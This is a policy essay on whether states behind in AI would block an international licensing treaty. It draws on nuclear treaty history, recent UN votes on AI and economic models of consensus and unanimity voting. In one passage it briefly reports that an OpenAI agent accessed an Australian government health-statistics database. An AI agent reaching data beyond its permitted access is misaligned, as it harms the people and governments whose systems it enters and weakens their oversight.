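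Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control, though the Americans did not try very hard to find out. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Some people in the West preferred threats. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman's government never issued such an ultimatum. The American public was tired of war, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of much of Europe. The United States could have punished refusal severely, but it was unwilling to accept the resulting harm to itself and its allies.

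The other countries did not build the authority without the Soviet Union, but it is doubtful that the United States still wanted it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Many of its officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. Both countries continued their weapons programmes during the talks, and the world's stock of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

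Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough causes to happen even without some of them. They think better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, and that success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. The Soviet refusal was enough to stop the plan, but American indifference might have stopped it anyway, so the case fits the blocking argument but is weak evidence for it. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case with limited Soviet sources, and that private companies, rather than governments, lead in AI.

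### India and the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a better test, because the major powers seem to have wanted an agreement in 1996. *Unfinished Business*, by the disarmament researcher Johnson (2009), follows the Geneva negotiations from start to finish. It concludes that the United States, Russia, China and France were sincere by the end, based on the concessions they made then.

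India had called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954, but by 1996 it objected that a ban would freeze nuclear weapons at different levels of development. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had already carried out the tests they needed, and could use the data to refine their weapons on computers. India said it would join only if they agreed to eliminate their weapons within ten years, and they refused. A runner-up in AI could similarly object that a cap on training compute would preserve the leader's advantage.

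Many diplomats suspected that India's disarmament demand was partly an excuse. India showed little interest in working with other non-aligned countries on disarmament language for the preamble, and its nuclear establishment was pressing for tests. A short-lived government reportedly authorised tests in May 1996 but fell before it could carry them out. India expected to be worse off inside the treaty whether it cared more about equality or about keeping its own nuclear option.

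#### A list with India on it

For most of the negotiations, delegates paid little attention to the entry-into-force clause. Then Britain, Russia and China insisted that the treaty should not take effect until India, Israel and Pakistan had ratified it along with the five recognised nuclear powers. The chairman, Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, put a version of this into his draft of 28 May, which required ratification by 37 states hosting certain parts of the treaty's monitoring network. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network.

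Ramaker's final version avoided singling out India by naming 44 states. All of them were taking part in the Conference on Disarmament in June 1996 and appeared on international lists of countries with nuclear reactors. Other delegations had suggested ways for the treaty to enter into force without some of these states, but Britain, Russia and China would not accept them. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said in July that any country that insisted on including India in the list did not want the treaty to enter into force.

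The British ambassador, Michael Weston, thought the strict clause would work because Pakistan would sign once it knew that the treaty could not bind it before India joined, and India would hate being left on its own. The American analyst George Perkovich correctly warned in early June that the clause would instead make the treaty an explosive issue in Indian politics. Pakistan voted for the treaty at the United Nations but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean when India signed.

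The outcome could have been different. After a group of scientists and former officials visited the White House, President Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, and Weston received instructions to be more flexible, but they came too late to have any effect. Johnson also reports that a former American official recalled a Russian memo suggesting that the five powers conclude the treaty among themselves. If the official remembered correctly, Russia might have accepted a clause without India.

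#### From Geneva to New York

In August India blocked consensus on the final text in the negotiating committee. It let the committee send a procedural report to the full conference, without the treaty attached. Then, with support from Iran, it stopped the conference from forwarding even that report to the UN General Assembly.

The other governments found a way around India's objection. On 22 August, just before the session closed, the Belgian ambassador used a speech of thanks to ask the conference to issue the treaty text as an official document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later, Australia asked the General Assembly, which could adopt the treaty by a vote, to take it up. By the time of the vote, the resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than enough to discourage India from trying to amend it.

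On 10 September 1996, the UN General Assembly voted 158 to three in favour of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with five abstentions and 19 members not voting (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it. India's no vote and procedural objections had held up the treaty for less than a month.

India has refused to ratify the treaty for thirty years. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while the clause remained. So far she has been right, although the treaty has very wide support. As of September 2025, it had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications (Bjertén, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, 2025). Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing on 1 September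 2026 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Even if India ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still need ratification by eight other states, including the three with the most powerful arsenals. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which had insisted that India ratify, has since cancelled its own ratification. The major powers wrote the clause to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, but it also lets any major power block the treaty indefinitely. A licensing treaty that required ratification by every country with an AI industry would carry the same risk, and the leading AI country might well be the first to block it.

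#### How well the premises fit

India expected to lose, and nobody offered it enough to change its mind. The other states accepted only one part of the treaty language it proposed in January 1996, a provision for later conferences to review whether the treaty was meeting the aims in its preamble. They were also unwilling to penalize refusal. Ramaker stated on the record that the entry-into-force clause carried no threat of sanctions and did not affect any state's right to stay out.

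The need for India's consent is much more doubtful. The Geneva conference needed it because of the consensus rule, but the General Assembly did not. After that, the treaty needed India only because the drafters had made its consent a condition for taking effect. They had persuaded themselves that a test ban without India was not worth having, and they set this condition even though India had already announced it would not join. Yet the 1963 treaty had taken effect within three months of signature without China or France, which was good evidence that a ban could begin without every important state.

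They may even have provoked the veto in Geneva. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames the veto on the clause, and some of Ghose's actions support this. On 8 August she proposed that the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications, and threatened to block the text if the clause still required India's. She had apparently stopped demanding a disarmament timetable as a condition. India would probably have stayed outside the treaty in any case, as it had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with a milder clause it might have let the others go ahead.

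The signatories have partly gone ahead with the test ban, although it is not legally in force. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes all of them as complying. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea began in 2006, but none of the three had signed. The monitoring network also works. Twenty stations detected North Korea's first test, when the network was only 60% complete.

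Members of the nuclear test ban treaty still cannot demand on-site inspections, because that power begins only when the treaty enters into force. A licensing regime that had likewise not entered into force would be weaker than the test ban. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion but not a training run in a data centre, so an AI inspectorate would depend far more on the right to go inside.

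### Pakistan and the fissile-material talks

Pakistan has used the consensus rule in Geneva to stop a treaty at a much earlier stage, before anyone could negotiate a text. The proposed treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations, but Pakistan then objected to how it would be carried out and refused in later years to let the talks begin. It argued that a ban on new production alone would leave it permanently behind India, which it believed had larger stocks. India had made a similar complaint about the five nuclear powers in 1996.

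Pakistan's objection has been harder to get round than India's because the fissile-material talks never produced an agreed text. In 1996 Belgium and Australia had a finished treaty to take to New York, with more than a hundred governments ready to vote for it. A state that wanted to stop an AI licensing treaty in a consensus body would therefore do better to object to the negotiating mandate than to wait for the final draft.

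## Why less advanced states might object, and whether they do

India in 1996 and Pakistan from 2009 both opposed treaties that they thought would keep them permanently behind their rivals. The first premise of the blocking argument is that states behind in AI would likewise expect joining a licensing regime to leave them worse off than staying outside it. No government has yet had to vote on such a regime, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of what different states would lose under different licences, what their diplomats have said, and how they have voted on milder measures.

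### Lost development

Many developing countries see AI mainly as a way to become richer. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, was on the team that negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that campaigners and many Western countries at first discussed AI as a human rights issue. Developing countries, which had been through the 2008 recession and then the Covid pandemic, wanted to talk about development and who would get access to the technology.

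A cautious regulator could harm a less advanced state. Suppose a new model can do part of a doctor's work, and a licensing body holds it back for a year because it might also help someone make a biological weapon. The delay would be a minor inconvenience for a country with plenty of doctors, but a country with very few would lose medical care that nobody else is going to provide. The two governments may agree on how dangerous the model is and still disagree about whether to wait. A single international licence would apply the same tradeoff between risk and benefit to every country, and a poor country may expect the rich ones to decide it.

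A cap on training could also stop a country from building its own models, though this depends heavily on the threshold. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could rule out a local-language model that a ministry or a large university might pay for. For most governments, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would rule out only models they could not afford anyway.

A government that the treaty does not affect might still worry that the leading states will lower the threshold as algorithms improve. A state that joined for that reason could find a decade later that the treaty now restricts it, and by then it might lose its chip supply if it left.

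### A permanent ranking

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual example of an unequal bargain. It recognises as nuclear powers only those states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and every other member must give up nuclear weapons. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by renouncing what it had already built. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but they accepted no deadline for disarming. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, again without a deadline. The following year, India demanded a ten-year deadline for disarmament.

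A cap on AI training could create a permanent class of licensed states, though none of the proposals for AI names one. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues allows the largest existing models but bans new ones, along with much of the research that could help a latecomer catch up. Countries whose companies trained the largest models before the treaty would stay ahead while it lasted, perhaps for decades.

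A licence based on safety standards, like Belfield's, is less open to this complaint because any developer that meets the standard can qualify. But meeting it takes security engineers, auditors and a competent national regulator. Most people with these skills are in countries that already have frontier companies, so the standard is much easier for developers there to meet.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

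A state that gives up training its own frontier models has to use someone else's and can lose access overnight, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026. Accepting a cap on training would have left their governments with fewer ways to prepare for another suspension.

Chinese open-weight models offer some protection against this. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that they already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Nobody can switch off a copy that a company in Jakarta runs on its own machines. But a licensing authority would probably be especially reluctant to approve the release of a powerful open-weight model, because nobody could take it back. Requiring a licence for release might therefore deprive less advanced states of the models that make them less dependent.

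Several less advanced states already depend on American permission to buy advanced chips. They might prefer an international regime, with published criteria and a right of appeal, over a rule that one government can rewrite at will. This would improve their position only if the supplier states gave up their separate controls or bound themselves to the common criteria. Otherwise, an importer would need two permissions instead of one.

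### Safety as a pretext

Dwan recalls that developing countries pushed back against the whole subject of AI safety during the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. She summarises their question as "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" Some suspected another Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This suspicion can arise even when everyone is honest. American officials might sincerely fear that a model will help terrorists and also notice that restricting it protects an American lead. A foreign government cannot easily tell which motive is driving the policy, particularly when the science of testing models is immature and some of the evidence is secret. It then has to decide whether to trust the people who say the model is dangerous, who have an obvious interest in being believed.

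The June suspension gave sceptics an example, because some American institutions regained access to Claude Mythos 5 while users abroad were still waiting for either model. But the commerce department lifted the remaining controls four days later, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to keep other countries behind. The episode is better evidence that a safety measure can favour the country imposing it than that this one was meant to.

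Dwan thinks attitudes have changed quickly since the Compact. She now sees growing agreement among governments that they need to discuss safety and how to manage risk. If she is right, what diplomats said in 2024 may be a poor guide to what they would say about a licence today.

### Rules written elsewhere

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them. That is about 61% of the UN's 193 members.

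The count of 118 is weak evidence of whether these countries would oppose a licensing regime, because it measures attendance rather than opinion. Some of the initiatives came from closed groups such as the G7, which a country cannot choose to join, and some of the absent governments may not have cared. A country also loses very little by missing the drafting of voluntary principles, since it can ignore or copy them. It would lose much more by missing the drafting of rules that could block chip shipments to its companies. The count does suggest which countries would write the first draft of those rules.

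Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, finds the same omission in an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wants governments to be able to stop the release of dangerous models, and proposes that a coalition of democracies coordinate rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan notes that the essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits the coalition might choose to hand out. He argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that rich states designed and then presented to them.

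Ryan's point is partly practical. Inspectors have to go where the risks are, including to countries outside the coalition, and those countries have to let them in. A government could object to having had no part in writing a rule even if it lost nothing under that rule. Giving it a say might be enough to satisfy it, but a government that objects to losing its chips will still object after it has been given a say.

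### Reasons to want controls

Less advanced states also have strong reasons to want someone to control frontier AI. Ryan lists hospitals with little spare capacity for emergencies, infrastructure poorly defended against cyberattack, and economies that depend on a few digital platforms. If a model helps someone make a contagious pathogen, the disease can spread from the country that built the model to others. A country with no AI companies would share the damage without having had the industry's jobs, profits or tax revenue.

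Even well-equipped governments have had trouble with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A country with a smaller security staff might not notice such an intrusion, and would have little leverage over the company if it did.

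Compulsory testing before release would deal with part of this problem and put little direct burden on a state without a frontier developer, because foreign companies would do most of the work and face most of the delay. The state would also learn what the models can do. The *Indian Express* article similarly argues that India should seek a place in any system for reporting AI incidents, because harm that starts elsewhere will reach Indian markets.

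Exposure to harm gives a government a reason to want a licensing regime to exist, but not necessarily a reason to join it. If the regime prevents an American or Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, Zambia is safer whether or not it has signed. If Zambia stayed out, it would be a free-rider with no motive to destroy the regime. A state that wants foreign models tested and has none of its own to submit does not fit the first premise of the blocking argument well.

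### From agreement to open dispute at the United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly was still able to adopt an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 other states backed the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That July it adopted a Chinese resolution calling for better access to AI for developing countries. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, explained that the gap between developed and developing countries was widening, as Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* records.

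In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact, and a global dialogue on governing AI, neither of which can license anything. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, supported the text but attached conditions. According to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate called the full inclusion of developing countries "key" and warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities, such as help in building technical capacity.

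The agreement broke down when the Assembly voted on the panel's members on 12 February 2026. It approved them by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the Shorouk News report *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection had been opaque. She also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

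A panel that only writes reports deprives no state of anything, so a vote for it is weak evidence that a state would accept licensing. But the vote does show that many less advanced states were willing to let an international body examine the dangers of AI. Despite the suspicion of AI safety that Dwan encountered in the Compact talks, Paraguay was the only one of these states to vote against the panel.

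### The call of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. That same week, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a call for international controls on frontier models. More than 20 countries and the European Union joined the call.

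The signatories want mandatory, independent safety tests before developers deploy new models, and international reporting of incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of ability, according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*. A compulsory test becomes a licence if a developer may not release a model that fails it, so the call is the closest thing so far to a vote on licensing.

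The signatories included less advanced states such as South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Germany. The Emirates' signature is perhaps the most interesting, because Belfield had expected the country to resent a regime that threatened its supply of chips. But the terms reported in the press don't limit chip purchases or cap training, so the Emirates could support testing other countries' models without putting its own data centres at risk.

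The call is also limited as evidence because it is not binding and "explore" is a modest commitment. Most governments did not sign it, but they may have opposed it, lacked interest or not been invited. The call does show that a state well behind the frontier can still want international controls, but not how many such states there are or whether they would accept a rule that limited what they could build or buy themselves.

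Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went somewhat further on 26 September, suggesting that governments consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves the details for later, like the UN's climate convention. He also wanted an international body to set technical standards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, likewise asked for a common legal framework.

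Balakrishnan thought it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. He compared safeguards to the brakes that let someone drive a fast car safely. He also said that any lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the best models or the most money. Singapore thus wants rules, with conditions on who makes them and who benefits.

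### The United States, China and India

The firmest objection in September came from the United States, which has the best models. President Trump told the General Assembly that the country would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump gave reporters a reason for avoiding deeper cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

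Trump's remark fits the first premise, although that premise was meant to describe less advanced states. A leading state can also expect to lose from a regime, because it has more to give up. The same administration voted against a resolution on military AI in late 2025, although the United States had supported a similar one in 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation warned of a "global governance regime". The reversal came with a change of president, so it may not be permanent. But American reluctance to accept inspection is older than this administration. Ryan recalls that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

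China did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, but it does not share the American objection to a UN role. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, Fu asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to Pax Silica, an American effort to make Western supply chains less dependent on China. A chip agreement among American allies, such as Belfield's, is presumably the kind of circle he meant.

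How much China would accept in practice is unclear. Asking for a consensus-based framework commits it to very little, because it could block any rule it disliked. The *Indian Express* article notes that Beijing presents AI abroad as a right to development, which appeals to many poorer countries, while tightly regulating its own companies. Its domestic rules suggest that it does not object to controls as such, but it might object to foreign inspectors or to a licence that stopped its companies from publishing model weights.

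India did not sign either, but neither its absence nor its history with nuclear treaties shows that it would reject a licence for AI. The *Indian Express* article, by an adviser on defence and technology policy, recommends that India join any open framework but accept oversight only if it gets fair access to computing power and models. This is one adviser's recommendation, not government policy. If the government did adopt it, other states could win India's agreement by providing that access, whereas in 1996 India set conditions that the nuclear powers were never going to accept.

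### The Russian resolution of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Russia promised support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue in the draft's title, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

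Most reports give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, but it gives the same figure for a trade resolution that the committee approved at the same session, so the 47 may be a mistake.

Russia's draft concerned access to AI and the UN's role in discussing its civilian uses. According to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), it affirmed the UN's central coordinating role and stressed technology transfer, digital sovereignty and closing the digital divide. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* reports that the draft's sponsors also warned against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI. Neither report mentions licences for training, chips or models. A government could consistently support both the resolution and a licensing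 regime, or oppose both.

Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China as voting for the Russian resolution on AI regulation. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, had mentioned an earlier complaint that it paid too much attention to open-source technology, and said negotiators had removed the most contentious passages. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

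Chumakov said that Western countries were using pretexts to avoid helping developing ones, and claimed that most delegations did not believe the Western arguments. But 79 is fewer than half of the 178 states that voted or abstained, if the usual count is right. Vedomosti reports that 140 states backed China's 2024 resolution on access to AI. Developing countries are unlikely to have lost interest in access since then, so Russia's sponsorship and the quarrel over procedure probably explain some of the drop to 79.

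Some developing countries also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real role in creating AI and setting rules for it. None of these is an objection to controlling frontier models.

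Norway led the call for an international institution and voted against the Russian draft two months later. China and India did not join the call but supported the draft. Both groups want the United Nations to act on AI, but Norway and its partners prioritize testing and verification, while the draft's supporters prioritize access and development. A licensing treaty that offered only testing and verification would give India, Brazil and Egypt little of what they voted for in November.

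## Unanimity and consensus

Whether India or Brazil could veto a licensing treaty it dislikes depends first on the voting rule. Unanimity and consensus both let a single state stop a decision, but they differ in how they treat states that abstain or are absent.

### Silence and absence

Unanimity requires every state to vote in favour, so a state that abstains or misses the vote blocks the decision just as if it had voted no. Some organisations are less strict. The European Union's treaties, for example, let its Council take a "unanimous" decision even when some governments abstain.

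Consensus requires less than unanimity. Under the founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), only a formal objection from a member present at the meeting prevents consensus, as South Centre's *Analytical Note on Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026) points out. A government that dislikes a proposal but stays silent or misses the meeting therefore does not block it.

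Decision by consensus could disadvantage a small state, because a state has to be present to object. If an AI body met for weeks at a time to discuss technical standards for chips, a large country could send specialists to every session, but a country with a handful of diplomats in the city might miss the only meeting at which it could have objected. Under strict unanimity, its absence would have blocked the decision.

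Consensus also gives some power to whoever chairs the meeting. InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, says the chair decides whether consensus exists, partly by a subjective sense of the meeting. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* quotes an account of the first UN climate conference, in Berlin, where Angela Merkel brought down the gavel on the final mandate while members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, were waving their flags. The article calls it an abuse of office to deny a state the floor so that it cannot object. A bold chair might get a licensing text past a reluctant delegate this way, but the delegate's government could still refuse to ratify it.

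### The cost of asking everyone

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They answer by adding up two costs that each member can expect.

The first cost is that of decisions other people take against the member's wishes. It is highest if any one person can act for the whole group, falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody would knowingly consent to a decision that harmed them. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who have to agree. If C(K) and D(K) are these two costs when K members out of N must consent, the best rule is the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K). For most activities this will be less than N.

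Reaching a decision becomes much harder as the voting rule approaches unanimity, because of bargaining. If 80 of 100 members must agree and one of them asks for too much, the others can turn to one of the remaining 20. If all 100 must agree, each member has a monopoly on something the others need and can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards to go to the most stubborn and apparently unreasonable members.

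*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, shows that the difficulty of reaching agreement depends on whether the group can replace a member who refuses, as well as on how many consents it needs. Getting any 97 of the UN's 193 members to agree would be easier than getting all the members of a 97-state organisation to agree, although both need 97 consents. Belfield's chip agreement needs only five consents, but none of the five suppliers can be replaced.

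Buchanan and Tullock think different decisions call for different voting rules. When a decision could take away something very valuable, such as a property right, they expect people to insist on something close to unanimity. Without that protection, people may prefer to make no collective decisions at all and put up with the harm their neighbours cause. A government that feared losing its chip supply in a vote might likewise refuse to discuss licensing until it had a veto.

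But a veto protects a state only from the regime's decisions. Kenya could use one to block a bad licensing rule, but not to stop the release of a dangerous American model. For a state with no frontier developer and weak defences against a pandemic or a cyberattack, having no rule may do more harm than sometimes losing a vote.

### How quickly the odds fall

Even if nobody bargains for advantage, a large group is unlikely to agree unanimously. Suppose a licensing treaty is so attractive that each state, deciding independently, will accept it with probability 0.99. The chance that all n states accept is then 0.99ⁿ. The table gives this chance for several groups, and also shows how it changes if states are slightly less or slightly more willing to accept.

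| States that must all accept | Each accepts with probability 0.95 | Each accepts with probability 0.99 | Each accepts with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, the suppliers in Belfield's scheme | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 42, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 128, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
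| 193, the members of the United Nations | 0.00005 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

For an even chance of unanimity at the United Nations, each state would have to accept with a probability of about 0.996.

Governments follow allies and regional groups, and they react to the same events, so their decisions are not independent. A serious accident with an AI system, for example, would make many of them more willing to sign at the same time. When states tend to agree with one another, a calculation that assumes independence understates the chance of unanimity. If the 193 members voted in 20 independent blocs, each of which accepted with probability 0.99, the chance would be 0.82 instead of 0.14. If they all voted as a single bloc, it would be 0.99.

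Rivalry can have the opposite effect, since one country's support for a treaty may make its rival suspicious. Whatever the pattern of alliances and rivalries, the chance of unanimity among 42 states must lie between 0.58 and 0.99, but among 193 states it could fall to zero.

Giving every state the same probability is probably a bigger mistake. Suppose that 192 UN members each accept with probability 0.995 and one determined opponent accepts with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.99, but if states decide independently, the chance that all accept drops from 14% to 2%. In late 2026 the United States would be such an opponent. Negotiators would therefore learn more by looking for the least willing state than by measuring average willingness.

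The probability may also depend on the voting rule. A state that would accept a treaty under majority voting might hold out under unanimity, because the power to block the treaty gives it bargaining power.

### Why governments use unanimity anyway

NATO and the WTO both need every member's agreement to make new rules, even though all this makes unanimity look like a poor choice for a large organisation. The economists Maggi and Morelli (2003) offer an explanation in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006. Most theories of voting assume that the losers will obey. Nobody can force a sovereign state to obey, so they ask which rule works best when states comply only if it suits them.

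In the model, a group of N governments considers a proposed action, such as a common tariff. Each government gains a benefit B only if all of them take part. Those whose cost of taking part is less than B favour the action, and those whose cost is more than B oppose it. Each government knows only its own cost, and they all vote before deciding whether to take part.

Suppose there are ten governments, the benefit to each is 1, and the cost is 0.5 for supporters and 1.8 for opponents. Each supporter gains 0.5 from the action and each opponent loses 0.8. With seven supporters, the supporters gain 3.5 in total and the opponents lose 2.4, so the action is worthwhile. With six, the supporters gain 3.0 and the opponents lose 3.2. Governments that did not yet know which side they would be on would therefore choose to act whenever at least seven were in favour. In general, if the benefit is B and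 the low and high costs are L and H, the action is worthwhile when the share of supporters is at least (H − B)/(H − L).

If someone could enforce the result, requiring seven votes out of ten would be the best rule. Without enforcement, an outvoted government saves 0.8 by refusing to take part, and its refusal destroys the benefit for everyone. In a one-off decision, the group can therefore act only when all ten agree. Unanimity needs no enforcement because no government has to do something it opposes.

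Governments that expect to make many decisions together have another reason to comply. In the model, if one of them disobeys, cooperation ends for good. An outvoted government obeys if what it would save now is no larger than what it would lose later:

H − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U

U is the average benefit a member gets from each decision. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values the next decision compared with the present one. It is higher when governments are stable and when the organisation makes decisions often.

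To continue the example, suppose that each government has an independent 80% chance of favouring any proposal. The seven-vote rule then gives each member an average benefit of 0.25 per decision, and outvoted governments obey it if δ is at least 0.76. Unanimity gives an average of only 0.05, because all ten favour only about one proposal in nine. But governments will obey it at any δ, so if they are less patient, with δ below 0.76, unanimity is the best rule they can keep.

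Only unanimity removes the temptation to refuse. If the group compromised by requiring nine of the ten votes instead of seven, the one outvoted government would still save 0.8 by refusing.

Maggi and Morelli also find that majority voting is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, and when less is at stake. An organisation may therefore do best to decide technical matters by majority and sensitive ones by unanimity, much as the European Union does. An AI body could decide by majority how to test a model but require every member's consent to lower the limit on training compute.

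### When a regime has weak sanctions

The model suggests that abolishing the veto may achieve little in a licensing regime with weak sanctions. If members voted, over Chinese objections, to halve the largest permitted training run but could not make China comply, Chinese developers would continue the larger runs while developers elsewhere stopped. The members might prefer a looser limit that China would comply with.

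A penalty could make even an impatient government obey a decision it voted against. If δ is 0.5 in the example, an outvoted government values future cooperation at 0.25 but saves 0.8 by disobeying. It would obey if disobedience also brought a penalty worth at least 0.55, such as the loss of chip imports. A regime able to impose that penalty could use majority voting.

This defence of unanimity assumes that any member can ruin the action by staying out. That is roughly true of a state that can host a large cluster for unlicensed developers, but not of most UN members, so the defence does not justify giving every state a veto.

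Maggi and Morelli suspect, but do not prove, that when some members could manage better than others without the organisation, the best rule may give a veto only to those better-placed members. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) derives voting weights from a similar model and finds that in some cases they resemble the distribution of power at the United Nations. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty follows the same reasoning by giving vetoes only to the United States and China.

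The model fits AI badly in two other ways. It assumes that governments choose a voting rule before they know which side they will be on, but real governments already know who leads in AI. It also assumes that members carry out each decision as soon as they agree to it. A cap on training would have to last for years, and a government that voted for it could change its mind after an election or a technical breakthrough and cheat, even if the original vote was unanimous.

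### The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva discussed whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. It met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, but the convention's 128 parties must agree by consensus to negotiate one.

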